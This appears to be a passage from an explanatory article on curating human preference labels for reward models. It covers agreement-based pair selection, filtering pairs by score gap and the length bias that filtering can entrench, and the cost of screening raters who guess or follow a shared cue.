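Low-agreement pairs were the worst choice on all three tasks, but random pairs beat high-agreement pairs on two of them. High-agreement pairs may be too easy, leaving the reward model without examples of finer distinctions. The test was small and covered one early round of feedback. The high- and low-agreement sets also shared 27 pairs because only 173 were usable.

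Agreement between raters was also a poor measure of progress. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for many raters, rose from about 0.1 to 0.45 over the full experiment, but policies trained on human labels fell behind those trained on labels computed from the true reward. After the last round of feedback, the policies trained on human labels scored 0.61 for standing, while the others scored 0.96. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people could no longer guide the figure once its movements were close to the target.

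Lin and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about easy pairs, using human labels from Anthropic's dataset. They trained a first reward model, kept the pairs whose two responses it scored most differently, and trained again on those. This improved both the reward model's predicted accuracy and the final language model, as judged by GPT-4. Their filter removes many doubtful labels. GPT-4 agreed with the human label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest score gaps, compared with 83% in the fifth with the largest.

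A filter like this could entrench a shared cue. In the length example, the first reward model's gap would be 1.99 points when the better answer is longer but only 0.08 when it is shorter. Keeping only the pairs with large gaps would discard the pairs that could expose the bias, those where the better answer is shorter.

### When screening beats collecting more labels

If poor raters guess, whether to screen is a matter of cost. The earlier applicants were 50 guessers and 50 able raters. Without screening, half the labels are guesses, so organizers need four times as many labels as they would from able raters alone. The test with 20 trials and a pass mark of 15 uses 2,000 judgments and admits about 1 guesser and 31 able raters, so organizers then need only about 1.07 times as many. If a screening judgment costs as much as a real one, screening is cheaper for any project that would need more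 than about 680 labels from able raters, which is equivalent to about 2,700 from the unscreened group.

If organizers could identify every guesser from the labels and give them no weight, they would need only twice as many labels, and screening would be worthwhile above about 2,100 labels. In that case, it makes sense to keep every rater and weight them, as Mathur and colleagues prefer. But estimating each rater's quality takes plenty of data on that person. In RGPO, most of the raters with extremely low scores had labeled very few pairs, and Aczel and colleagues found that modeling rater quality gave little advantage when there were few raters or few comparisons per rater.

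If poor raters follow the same cue, collecting more labels from the same group won't correct the error. In the example with p = 0.8, the observed rate would stay at 0.48 however many labels the original group added. Cutting the cue-followers' share of the labels from 40% to 20% raises the rate to 0.64, so most labels again favor the better answer. To screen out such raters, the test needs pairs in which the cue points to the worse answer.

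The same expert-checked pairs can also help estimate how reliable raters are. If organizers mix some of them unmarked into the real work and fix their answers when estimating reliability, the estimates will depend on raters' accuracy as well as their agreement with each other. A developer who can get only a few hundred such pairs should therefore choose many of them from cases where raters, or a reward model trained on their labels, might be following something other than quality.
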